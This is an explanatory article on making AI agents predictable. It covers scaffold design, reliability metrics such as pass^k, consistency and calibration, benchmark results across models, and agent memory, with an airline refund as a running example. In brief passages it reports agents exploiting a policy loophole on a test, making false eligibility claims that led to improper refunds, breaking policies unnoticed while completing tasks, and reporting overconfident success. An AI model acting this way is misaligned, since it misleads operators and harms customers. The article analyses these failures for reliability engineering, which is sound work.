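# Designing AI agents to behave predictably: memory, grounding, guardrails, validation and coordination

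## AI agents and the five parts built around the model

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools and reading the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists the common types as agents that write code, do research, operate a computer through its screen or talk with customers. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can cancel a flight or pay out money, so the people who run one want to know beforehand what it will do. Its behaviour depends partly on the model and partly on the software around it, which engineers call the scaffold: the instructions, tools, stored information, checks, and code that decides what happens next. Memory, grounding, guardrails, validation and coordination are five parts of the scaffold that designers can shape to make an agent's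 behaviour easier to predict.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model produces text one fragment, or token, at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, the software running it picks one, and the process repeats. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. In each call, it can use what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, and the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. If someone bought a ticket this morning, the model has no record of it until software adds one to the context window.

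A tool is an ordinary function, such as a database lookup, that the model can request but cannot run. The model writes a structured request that gives the tool's name and input values. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. The agent loop repeats this cycle of reading the context, deciding on a next step, acting and observing the result until the work ends or a limit stops it. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with every message, tool call and result in order.

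The terms "harness" and "scaffold" have no settled meanings. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, wrote its glossary after a staff member heard many differing explanations of them at a 2026 machine-learning conference. The glossary distinguishes between what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. Anthropic uses the two words interchangeably. The broad sense of "scaffold", meaning everything in the agent except the model, is more useful for asking what design contributes.

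Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, writes the loop in symbols. At step *t* the agent collects an observation *oₜ* from its environment and retrieves relevant memory *mₜ*. The model π then proposes an action:

*ãₜ* ~ π( · | *oₜ*, *mₜ* )

The sign ~ means that the action is drawn from a probability distribution over possible actions, which the model supplies. A set of checks V then turns the proposal *ãₜ* into a validated action *âₜ*, the scaffold executes *âₜ*, and both the environment and the memory change before the next round. The notation distinguishes the action the model proposes from the one the system executes. In a bare agent the two are always identical, because no checks are applied to the proposal.

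### One refund request

Airline customer service has been a standard test case for agents since *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulated airline with 300 flights, 500 customers and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools and a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. *τ²-Bench* (2025) revised the policies and tasks, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026) still scores agents on 50 airline cases from *τ²-Bench*.

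As a smaller example, suppose an airline runs an agent with three tools, which read a booking, cancel it and pay a refund. The written policy allows a refund within 24 hours of purchase. It also requires the agent to describe any change and get an explicit yes before making it, a rule that *τ²-Bench* also sets for its agents. At 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, a customer writes to ask the agent to cancel a booking and refund her $240.

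The scaffold assembles the first context from the instructions, the policy, descriptions of the three tools, the customer's message and the current time, since a model has no clock of its own. The model responds with a request to read the booking. The scaffold runs the lookup and adds the record, which gives the purchase time as 6:10 p.m. on Monday. On the second call, the model works out that 19 hours and 50 minutes have passed and tells the customer that she qualifies, that cancelling will release her seat, and that $240 will go back to her card. After she says yes, the third call produces a cancellation request, and the tool returns a "cancelled" status. The fourth call produces the refund request, and the tool returns a payment reference. On the fifth call, the model writes a closing message and the run ends.

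A routine refund takes five calls to the model and three to tools. The 24-hour rule exists only as a sentence in the context window, and the cancellation tool would cancel a six-month-old booking too. Real systems enforce some rules in their tools and leave others as text, which hold only when the model applies them correctly. Yao and colleagues deliberately copied that mixture. Their booking tool returns an error if the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but it accepts any number of paid bags, even though the policy sets different allowances for different passengers.

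Text can also be read in ways its writers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem from the same family of tests, found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned. The run failed the test, and an airline might well consider it a failure too.

### Why runs differ and early mistakes last

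If the same customer sent the same message again, the run might go differently. The software running the model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same input can produce different outputs, and a small difference in wording early on changes what the model reads at every later step. Yao and colleagues used this effect to test consistency. They repeated each conversation with the same task and database, and found that the random draws behind the agent's and the simulated customer's messages produced enough variety for the test. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61 percent of their retail tasks on a single attempt, but the chance of it succeeding in all eight of eight attempts at the same task was only about 25 percent. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so these scores are out of date, but the source of the variation remains. Always picking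 the most probable token would remove that source, but customers would still phrase things differently and, as Xu points out, tools fail and vary too.

The other difficulty comes from the loop, because whatever the agent writes goes back into its context window. If the third message contains a false statement, the model is still working from it at the ninth, alongside the policy and the database results, and often nothing marks it as less trustworthy.

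*MemComposer* (2026), a paper on how agents can assemble useful memories, includes the log of an airline run in which this seems to have happened. A customer wanted to cancel because of a change of plan and expected a full refund. The agent replied that the cancellation qualified because the booking was less than 24 hours old, and asked for confirmation. The customer confirmed, the agent called the cancellation tool, and the record then showed a $104 charge and a $104 refund. According to a self-review attached to the log, the agent should have refused and left the database unchanged.

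The review places the root cause at the cancellation call, where the agent acted without verifying that the reason was eligible. The message two turns earlier looks like the better candidate. If a booking under 24 hours old qualifies, as that message implied, then its claim about this booking was presumably false. Given that claim, the later steps were in order. The customer accepted an offer, and the tool carried out a well-formed request. The confirmation step was meant as a safeguard, but it could only establish what the customer wanted, which was the money.

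Longer runs make this worse. If each of ten steps has an independent 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. With fifty steps it falls to about 36 percent. An agent's steps are not independent, though, so the true chance can be lower or higher. Mistakes can "propagate and compound", in Anthropic's phrase, when later steps build on them. But the loop also gives the model chances to recover. In a sample trajectory from *τ²-Bench*, a phone-support agent has the customer switch off airplane mode, learns that there is still no signal, and moves on to the SIM card. The customer reseats it and the signal returns. The agent could recover because a tool result contradicted its first diagnosis. In the logged refund, no tool result exposed the mistake, because a wrongful cancellation returns the same status as a proper one.

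### Where the five parts sit

Each part of the scaffold does a different job in the refund run. Memory is what the agent keeps, such as the booking number and the customer's confirmation from earlier in the conversation, or a note about a complaint she made last month. Grounding is what it looks up, so that the purchase time comes from the booking record rather than the customer's recollection or the model's guess. Guardrails limit what it may do. For example, code in the refund tool could reject any payment on a booking more than 24 hours old, whatever the model outputs. Validation checks its work, for instance by reading the booking again to confirm the cancellation and the payment before the agent reports them to the customer. Coordination arranges the steps and the agents. The agent checks eligibility, then gets the customer's confirmation, then cancels the booking, and if a second agent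 handles payments, the first passes it the facts it needs.

The boundaries between the parts are less clear in practice than in their definitions. The model could compare the purchase time with the current time after a lookup, the refund tool's code could do it, or a separate review could do it before payment. Any of these checks might have stopped the $104 refund, and a team that used all three might never learn which one was preventing improper refunds.

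Industry guidance nonetheless treats the parts as separate decisions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, publishes a design guide for agents called the Agentic AI Lens. One of its pages, *Predictable agent behavior*, divides an agent into compute, memory, cognition and orchestration, and describes each as a point where a workflow can fail. It recommends building them as independent layers so that if one fails, the others keep running in a known, reduced mode. These four layers differ somewhat from the five parts above, but the full list of 150 practices in AWS's *Appendix A* covers all five.

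| Part | Where AWS lists it | One practice it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Reliability | Save the agent's state at checkpoints so that it can recover |
| Grounding | Reliability | Ground the agent's reasoning in real information |
| Guardrails | Security | Implement guardrails and alignment controls |
| Validation | Operational excellence | Test in several layers |
| Coordination | Reliability | Use an arbiter agent to coordinate several agents |

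The reasoning behind the list starts with the variation between runs. AWS's *Predictable task execution* accepts that models are non-deterministic and recommends limiting the effects by giving each agent one narrow task, the fewest permissions it needs, clear instructions, and human oversight that depends on how risky and how reversible an action is. The airline's agent, for example, might read bookings freely but wait for a person before paying an unusually large refund. AWS's *Design principles* add that expectations once written in a prompt should become interfaces that software can enforce. Moving the 24-hour rule from the policy text into the refund tool is a small example.

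AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information* recommends that when a lookup fails, the agent continue with what the model learned in training and communicate the uncertainty. That seems reasonable for a question about cabin baggage, but it would be a poor rule for a refund because the training data doesn't include when this customer bought her ticket.

All of this shows what AWS recommends, not whether the recommendations work. AWS states that organizations following its approach spend less time repairing infrastructure, but it gives no figure, and the products it names at each level of maturity are largely its own. Its risk ratings do not help much in choosing between the parts, because it marks 90 of the 150 practices as high risk, including all five in the table.

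An agent's overall score does not show how much each part contributes to predictable behaviour. The airline score in *AppSci-Bench* requires the database to end in exactly the right state and the agent to have told the customer every required fact. A language model also judges whether the agent complied with the policy, but that judgment does not count towards the score. An agent can therefore pass while behaving badly. *MemComposer* records one such run, in which the reservation rightly stayed unchanged but the agent kept offering compensation that the policy did not justify. To credit one part of the scaffold with an improvement, a researcher has to hold the model and the tasks fixed, run the agent with and without that part, and repeat the runs often enough to rule out luck. Even then, a result from simulated customers does not establish how the same agent would behave with real ones.

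## What it means for an agent to be predictable

Predictability, in the broad sense, is how well people can foresee what a system will do, when it will fail and how badly. An airline might test its refund agent on a thousand past requests and find that it handled 80 percent of them correctly. It would still not know which requests the agent will get wrong, whether the agent would get the same ones wrong again tomorrow, whether it will give any warning, or how much harm a failure will do.

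Reliability engineers have long considered average performance too little evidence that a machine is dependable. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. They say a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, which may no longer be valid once someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. Their definition of failure covers unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results, so an agent that pays a correct refund without checking who is asking has failed. An agent works properly if it recognizes that it lacks the information to decide and passes the case to a person.

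### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A solves the same 80 percent of its tasks every time and always fails the rest, while agent B solves every task 80 percent of the time. Both average 80 percent. The airline could accept agent A, because a few rounds of testing would show which kinds of request to send to staff. Testing couldn't identify such requests for agent B, because any request can fail on any day.

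Repeated runs tell the two apart. The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, a newsletter article, explains two measures that start from the same set of repeats. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. A third measure comes from Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, the team behind Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of test results. They call it outcome consistency. If *p* is the agent's chance of succeeding at a given task, and runs are independent, the three are:

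pass@*k* = mean over tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = mean over tasks of *p*ᵏ

outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | over 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Agent B's pass@5 score is almost perfect. That score fairly describes the agent for a programmer who can run it five times and keep the version that passes the tests, but not for an airline customer, who gets only one conversation.

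The consistency formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. The variance is largest, at ¼, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), or (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The Princeton University team's first draft estimated the variance incorrectly, so any disagreement between runs reduced a task's score to 0, even when the agent succeeded in four runs out of five. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake, and the final version has the corrected formula.

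Even the corrected score overstates an agent's consistency when there are few runs. Agent B's true consistency is 0.36, but with five runs per task it would score about 0.49 on average, because all five runs would succeed by chance on a third of its tasks. With three runs, it would score about 0.57. The team described the runs it observed rather than estimating the underlying probabilities. This is defensible, but it means that scores from different numbers of runs are not comparable.

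Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. GPT-4o's retail score, for instance, fell from 61 percent on one attempt to 25 percent when it had to succeed on all eight. An agent like A would have stayed at 61 percent, and one like B would have dropped to 0.61⁸, or about 2 percent. GPT-4o must have handled some tasks dependably and gotten many others right only some of the time.

### Many steps in one run

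The earlier figure of 82 percent for a run of ten independent steps at 98 percent each comes from the same multiplication, but the steps don't have to be independent. The chance that all ten are right is the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. So if each step has a 98 percent chance of being right when every step before it was right, the chance of a run with no mistakes is still 82 percent, however much a mistake would affect later steps. Those effects change how bad the other 18 percent of runs are.

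The figure is wrong when 98 percent is an average over different kinds of runs. Suppose nine requests in ten are straightforward and the agent gets every step right, while the tenth involves a confusing fare rule and the agent has only an 80 percent chance of getting each step right. The average per step is still 98 percent, but the agent completes about 91 percent of runs without a mistake, because the mistakes are concentrated in the same few runs. This agent behaves more like agent A and is easier to manage.

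Recovering from mistakes also lowers the failure rate. If the agent noticed and repaired half of its mistakes before they did any harm, each step would in effect be 99 percent safe instead of 98, and the failure rate over ten steps would fall from about 18 percent to about 10.

A design can also look safer than it is when its parts fail for the same reasons. Two checks that each miss one in ten errors would together miss one in a hundred if their misses were independent, but up to one in ten if they tend to miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a designer can't simply multiply their separate reliabilities.

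### Four dimensions of reliability

Outcome consistency measures only whether repeated runs end the same way. The Princeton researchers borrowed from fields such as nuclear and aviation safety to build a fuller set of twelve measures, according to *New Paper*, the post announcing their first draft. They group the measures under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency covers the path an agent takes and the resources it uses, as well as its outcomes. The researchers compare the mix of actions in successful runs of the same task. They compare the order of actions separately, by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. They also measure how much time, money and tool use vary. A data-analysis agent that makes three tool calls one day and 47 the next for the same request is hard to budget for, even if both answers are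 right. However, an agent that can vary its path may cope better when one route is blocked, and the researchers suggest leaving out the path scores where flexibility matters more.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Princeton University's *Methodology* defines it as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80 percent of tasks as originally worded and 72 percent after rewording scores 0.90. *Methodology* uses the same ratio for tool failures and for changes in format, such as a database that starts returning "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00".

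The third heading, predictability, has a much narrower meaning than the one at the start of this section. It refers to whether the agent's confidence tracks its success. When the agent finishes a task, the researchers ask it for a number from 0 to 100 expressing how sure it is that it succeeded, and then compare the numbers with the results in three ways:

- Calibration groups the tasks by stated confidence and measures the gap between confidence and actual success in each group. The score is 1 minus the average gap, so an agent that is right on 55 percent of the tasks where it claims 90 is badly calibrated.
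- Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.
- The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated even when its discrimination is no better than chance. If agent A answered "80 percent" after every task, its calibration would be perfect and its discrimination would be 0.5. The airline would have an accurate estimate of the overall success rate but no help in deciding which refunds to check.

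Safety, the last heading, concerns broken rules and the harm they do. A language model reads the record of each run and looks for violations such as a wrong refund amount or a skipped identity check, then rates the severity of what it finds. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. The team weights the worst violation in each of the others at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and takes the average as the typical severity. The safety score is then:

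safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity when one occurs)

Reading the whole record matters because a run can end well even after the agent has broken a rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in the production environment of MontyCloud, a cloud management company, in which agents completed their tasks while departing from expected policies or checks. The existing assessment methods did not detect these departures. The observation comes from one company and does not show how common the problem is.

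The team leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, a simple average of the other three measures, because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The safety formula has a milder form of the same weakness. Breaking a rule on 4 percent of tasks with the worst possible severity lowers an agent's safety score exactly as much as breaking one on 16 percent with the lowest severity, so an airline would want to see separately how often an agent breaks rules and how severe the violations are.

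### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The Princeton University team applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest dates from March 2024, and the newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from spring 2026. The team used two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and calculation. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, from which the team left out 24 of the 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

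The team planned to run each task five times under ordinary conditions. Where a model allowed it, they switched off random sampling of tokens, so that any remaining differences came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not offer that setting. Further runs tested robustness. A language model rewrote each task in five ways, using typos and abbreviations like those of real customers. The test software also made a fifth of tool calls hit problems such as a timeout or a server error, often letting a retry succeed.

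Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. One plausible reason is that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent answering a question on the open web has far more.

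Some measures improved more than others. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run, but in varying order. Most handled broken tools well, but some did worse when a customer phrased the request differently. Calibration clearly improved. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some recent models. Newer models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

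The dashboard has a page for each model on the airline tasks, including Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. "Clean" refers to the 26 verified tasks.

| Airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
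| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points and outcome consistency by only 0.03. These figures need caution because they appear to come from three runs per task, not the planned five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5 percent matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three for each of 26 tasks), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five for each) gives that figure. The other two accuracies also fit 78 runs. If that is right, GPT-5.5 had the same result every time on 21 of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.2 on 20, so the difference in consistency is one task. The slight fall in compliance is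 one run. The rise in accuracy, from 47 successes to 62, is better supported.

GPT-5.5 did less well on the open-ended questions. Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model reports 62.8 percent accuracy on GAIA and a consistency of 0.61 across outcomes, paths and costs, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks. An operator who had tested the model only on structured customer service would overestimate how well it would perform as a research assistant.

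The overall gain also looks small partly because of the scale. Across all 15 agents, with the two benchmarks combined, Princeton University lists accuracies from about 17 to 80 percent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails at five tasks in six still scores 0.69, which leaves little room for improvement. The researchers describe their choice and weighting of the measures as subjective. The flat results for particular measures, above all consistency and discrimination on GAIA, support their conclusion better than the overall score does.

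The study compares models by running them all on the same scaffold for each benchmark, chosen because it performed well, so the results do not measure what a different memory, a guardrail or an extra check would add. The researchers acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different reliability profiles. The same group has some evidence that the scaffold affects accuracy. On the front page of *HAL*, Princeton University's general leaderboard for agents, the group reports that Opus 4.5 did drastically better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, with an updated scaffold built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Part of that gain came from correcting grading errors by hand, and the note covers success rates, not reliability.

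The dashboard has no results for models released after May 2026, and the team says it had not yet had a chance to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. It is unclear whether the gap between accuracy and reliability has narrowed since then.

### Consistent failure and misplaced confidence

An agent that fails in the same way every time scores perfectly on outcome consistency, and it is predictable in a useful sense. The Princeton University team found an example while auditing its own GAIA scaffold. The agent failed on every task with an Excel spreadsheet attached, because the scaffold lacked a software component for opening the file. Because the agent always failed on these tasks, a developer could find the cause and fix it permanently. If the component had loaded two times in three, the agent would have been more accurate but harder to repair.

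Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in a fifth of its airline runs but scored 0.761 for consistency, not far below GPT-5.5. Assuming three runs per task, 19 of the 26 tasks had the same outcome each time, and at least 16 of those were failures. It also scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness to rewording, which is easier for an agent that has little accuracy to lose. Someone with these test results could predict its behaviour on these tasks quite well, even though it usually fails them.

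The agent's reported confidence would have misled anyone who relied on it. Its calibration score of 0.329 means an average gap of 67 points between confidence and success. Because the agent succeeds 20 percent of the time, a gap that wide is possible only if it is overconfident. Its discrimination score of 0.411, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, means it tended to be slightly more confident about the tasks it failed. The judge also found at least one rule violation in 64 percent of runs. An agent like this can be consistent and still be dangerous, and relying on its confidence for an untested request is worse than having no warning.

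GPT-5.5's Brier score of 0.844 for its confidence estimates is far better than Claude 3 Haiku's 0.380, but part of that follows from accuracy alone. Giving every task the same 79.5 percent chance of success, which is GPT-5.5's overall accuracy, would score 1 − 0.795 × 0.205, or about 0.84. The model's own estimates were barely better. GPT-5.2's estimates scored 0.695, worse than the 0.76 it would have scored by using its overall accuracy for every task. GPT-5.5's discrimination of 0.720 is more encouraging because it means the model ranks its successes above its failures more often than not. An airline could use that ranking to choose which refunds a person should review, but it would still miss some of the bad ones.

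### Whether better models make the question redundant

A sceptic could argue that reliability needs separate measurement only for now, because it should improve too if accuracy keeps rising. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim total confidence, so a reliability score would add nothing.

The researchers accept the argument only for models with perfect accuracy. They reply that models are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that people write harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models are perfect, two with the same accuracy can behave quite differently, as agents A and B do. Only one of those agents allows targeted repairs and sensible limits on what it handles.

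The formula for outcome consistency gives the sceptic a stronger case than this reply suggests, because a highly accurate agent can't be very inconsistent from one run to the next. For a given average accuracy, consistency is lowest when an agent spreads its failures evenly, as B does. That minimum is 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 percent. The Brier score rises with accuracy in a similar way, so some of what the team counts as reliability does result from capability alone.

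Accuracy doesn't measure how serious an agent's errors are or whether the agent can recognize them. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day at 99 percent accuracy gets about ten wrong, whether it tells those ten customers the wrong baggage allowance or cancels their bookings by mistake. It also may not be able to identify which ten it got wrong. The researchers point out that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

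## Memory: what an agent keeps and reuses

Memory is the information an agent system keeps from earlier steps or sessions and supplies to the model later. It can make an agent steadier, because the model itself retains nothing between calls. But it also changes what the agent starts with. When researchers repeat a test to measure consistency, every run starts from the same instructions and the same database, while an agent in service may start each day with information kept from the day before. If an airline tests such an agent in March, the agent it runs in June will be slightly different.

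### Context window, working record and persistent store

People use "memory" to mean three different things. The first is the context window, which the scaffold has to refill for every call. The second is a working record, which holds the state of the current task outside the window, such as the booking number, the customer's approval, and that the cancellation has gone through but the refund has not. The third is a persistent store, which outlasts the task, so information recorded during one customer's case can turn up in another's.

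*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides long-term memory by content. Semantic memory holds facts about the agent's environment, episodic memory holds past requests and what the agent did, and procedural memory holds methods, such as reading the fare rule before quoting a refund.

Engineers who run agents for many organizations at once also ask who may see each entry. Daly, in *Context Engineering for Commercial Agent Systems*, a field guide based on work at a software company with hundreds of business customers, gives every entry a scope and a type. Daly reports that the most common failure in early systems is letting records of past cases or facts be treated as policy. Suppose an airline's agent once granted a refund on the second day because of a storm. If the agent retrieves that record a month later and treats it as a rule, the next customer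 gets a refund the airline never meant to offer.

### From writing an entry to deleting it

He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, describe a memory system with three functions:

*M* = *I*(*H*)

*C* = *R*(*q*, *M*)

*ŷ* = *G*(*q*, *C*)

*H* is the raw history of messages and actions, and *I* is the process that turns it into a store *M*. For a question *q*, the search *R* picks out a few entries *C* from *M*, and the model *G* writes the answer *ŷ* from *q* and *C*. The model never reads all of *M*. It has to answer without any fact that the process *I* dropped or the search *R* missed.

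The first operation is deciding what to write to memory. A scaffold can save every finished case, use a language model to select which ones to save, or leave the choice to a person. It can also keep the agent doing the work from making this decision. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), that agent can read shared memory but has no tool for creating, updating or deleting entries, so a run that goes wrong can't change what later runs read.

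An agent's memory can be stored as whole transcripts, short summaries, separate facts or a graph of linked facts. Most systems also build a search index over the entries. Daly's team let some data exist only in its index, and deletion became unreliable. The team went back to keeping authoritative records, each with its origin and retention rule, and treated the index as a copy that software could rebuild at any time.

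Merging keeps near-duplicates and contradictions from building up in the store. The software compares each new entry with similar existing ones, then discards the new entry, combines it with an existing one, or gives one precedence over the other.

Retrieval usually works by similarity. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the entries closest to the current request. However, similar requests can fall under different rules. A refund request looks much the same whether the airline or the customer cancelled, but different rules may apply.

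A system can correct a memory entry by overwriting it, or by marking it as superseded and keeping it for audit while withholding it from the model. It can also delete entries based on their age or past usefulness. A code sample in Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) retires entries after 30 days. Xiong and colleagues tested two other rules, one that deletes entries the agent has rarely retrieved in a recent period and one that deletes entries whose past uses led to poor results.

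An early design, MemGPT (2023), borrowed the idea of virtual memory from operating systems and gave the model explicit operations for reading from and writing to a store outside its context window.

### What memory adds to predictability

The simplest benefit is recovery after an interruption. Suppose the scaffold crashes just after the refund tool has paid out $240. An agent that restarts from the customer's first message may pay again, but if it first reads a working record that includes the payment reference, it can go straight to the closing message. This requires only the kind of checkpoint that AWS recommends, not a persistent store.

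Memory can also help an agent stay consistent within a long conversation. *Remember When It Matters* (2026), which adds a separate memory agent to the one doing the task, notes that airline and retail tasks often require the agent to apply a rule many turns after it first appeared. In selected runs examined in the paper, memory helped when it brought back a specific policy clause or customer detail just as the main agent was about to ignore it. These examples don't show how often that happens.

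A persistent store can also lead an agent to give the same kind of customer the same answer. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new request closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, which they call experience-following. This makes answers to similar requests more consistent, whether or not they are right.

Few tests measure that effect directly. Many memory benchmarks test whether an agent can recall a detail from a long chat, which doesn't show whether it does its job any better. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) presents 450 tasks in travel, customer support and shopping, with simulated customers and a database that the agent can change. The benchmark runs each task five times and reports both average success and pass^5, the share of tasks that succeed in all five runs. GPT-5.1 without memory completed fewer than half of the tasks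 reliably, and its pass^5 on travel tasks was only about 30 percent.

Microsoft believes memory should fix this inconsistency, but a baseline without memory can't establish that. About two weeks later, the company reported a modest improvement of about 5 percent on STATE-Bench and Tau-Bench with its own product's procedural memory, which extracts a "when to use" and a "what to do" from past runs and inserts them into similar tasks. Microsoft does not specify whether the gain is in average success or in pass^5, or whether 5 percent means five percentage points.

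### Long conversations and superseded facts

Current models can take in very long texts, so a designer might skip the memory store and leave the whole history in the context window. He et al. tested this with questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. They gave three models the whole history, only the passages containing the answer, or the passages that two rounds of ordinary search found.

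| Correct answers (%) | No history | Whole history | Two rounds of search | Only the relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.0 | 58.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9.0 | 68.4 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.6 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 92.8 |

The models scored 9 to 16 points lower with the whole history than with only the relevant passages, even though the history contains those passages. The loss is smallest for the strongest model. Luna ran at a low reasoning setting, and some of its results cover only a fifth of the questions, so differences of a few points in its row mean little. Shortening the context doesn't always help. On MINT-Eval, where questions involve several pieces of interfering information, Luna scored 39.7 percent with the whole history and 34.5 percent with two rounds of search.

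An agent also has to keep track of facts that change. A customer may ask to cancel two seats and then, 20 messages later, decide to keep one. Both statements are in the context, and the agent has to act on the second. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "state drift" for cases where the agent has the current fact in its context but acts on a stale or incomplete version. They gave the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 LongMemEval questions with all the necessary evidence in the prompt. It got 36 wrong, and judges from two model families agreed that 16 of those errors were drift. Human annotators tended to find less drift than the model judges did, so 16 is more likely too high than too low.

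Fan and colleagues then built StateMemBench, with 234 simulated conversations in which someone revises a number, a rule or a decision. Software replays the changes to compute the right answer, and also computes the wrong answer that a reader who missed them would give. With the full transcript in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 Nano 27.7 percent. DeepSeek did no better on the shorter conversations, which are only about 3,000 tokens (a few pages), than on the longer ones, so length alone can't explain the failures.

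These scores are weak evidence of how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the researchers designed the scenarios as traps. They also used small, cheap models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. On a separate sample of 50 LongMemEval questions, switching reasoning on did not help DeepSeek, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

As a remedy, Fan and colleagues tested a store that records each fact separately and marks it as superseded when a later message replaces it. This raised DeepSeek's score to 36.3 percent. Most of the gain came from the marking, which raised the score from 17.4 to 29.8 percent when added to plain fact extraction. They treat these margins as an upper bound because the method and the traps come from the same ideas.

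They also tested a much simpler approach on samples of 60. Before answering, the model had to write out the history of each relevant value, with turn numbers, and then state its current value. This raised the scores of six existing memory and search systems by 32 to 67 points. Part of the gain also appeared with a control prompt of the same length that asked for relevant notes without that structure. The structure itself added 15 to 32 points. The model needs the whole transcript to do this, so the approach stops working once the history no longer fits in the context window.

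### How one wrong entry spreads

Suppose that on Monday night the airline's agent stores a wrong refund rule. It handled a storm-related exception that afternoon, and the summary it saved reads "refunds are available within 48 hours of purchase" when the real limit is 24. The airline handles 200 refund requests a day, and the search returns this entry in 30 percent of them:

0.30 × 200 = 60 cases a day

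By Friday night the agent has handled 240 customers with this entry in its memory. Most may still get the right answer, because a booking less than 24 hours old qualifies for a refund under either rule. But if one in six of each day's 60 bookings is between 24 and 48 hours old, and the agent follows the stored rule each time, it pays ten improper refunds a day, or 40 by Friday night.

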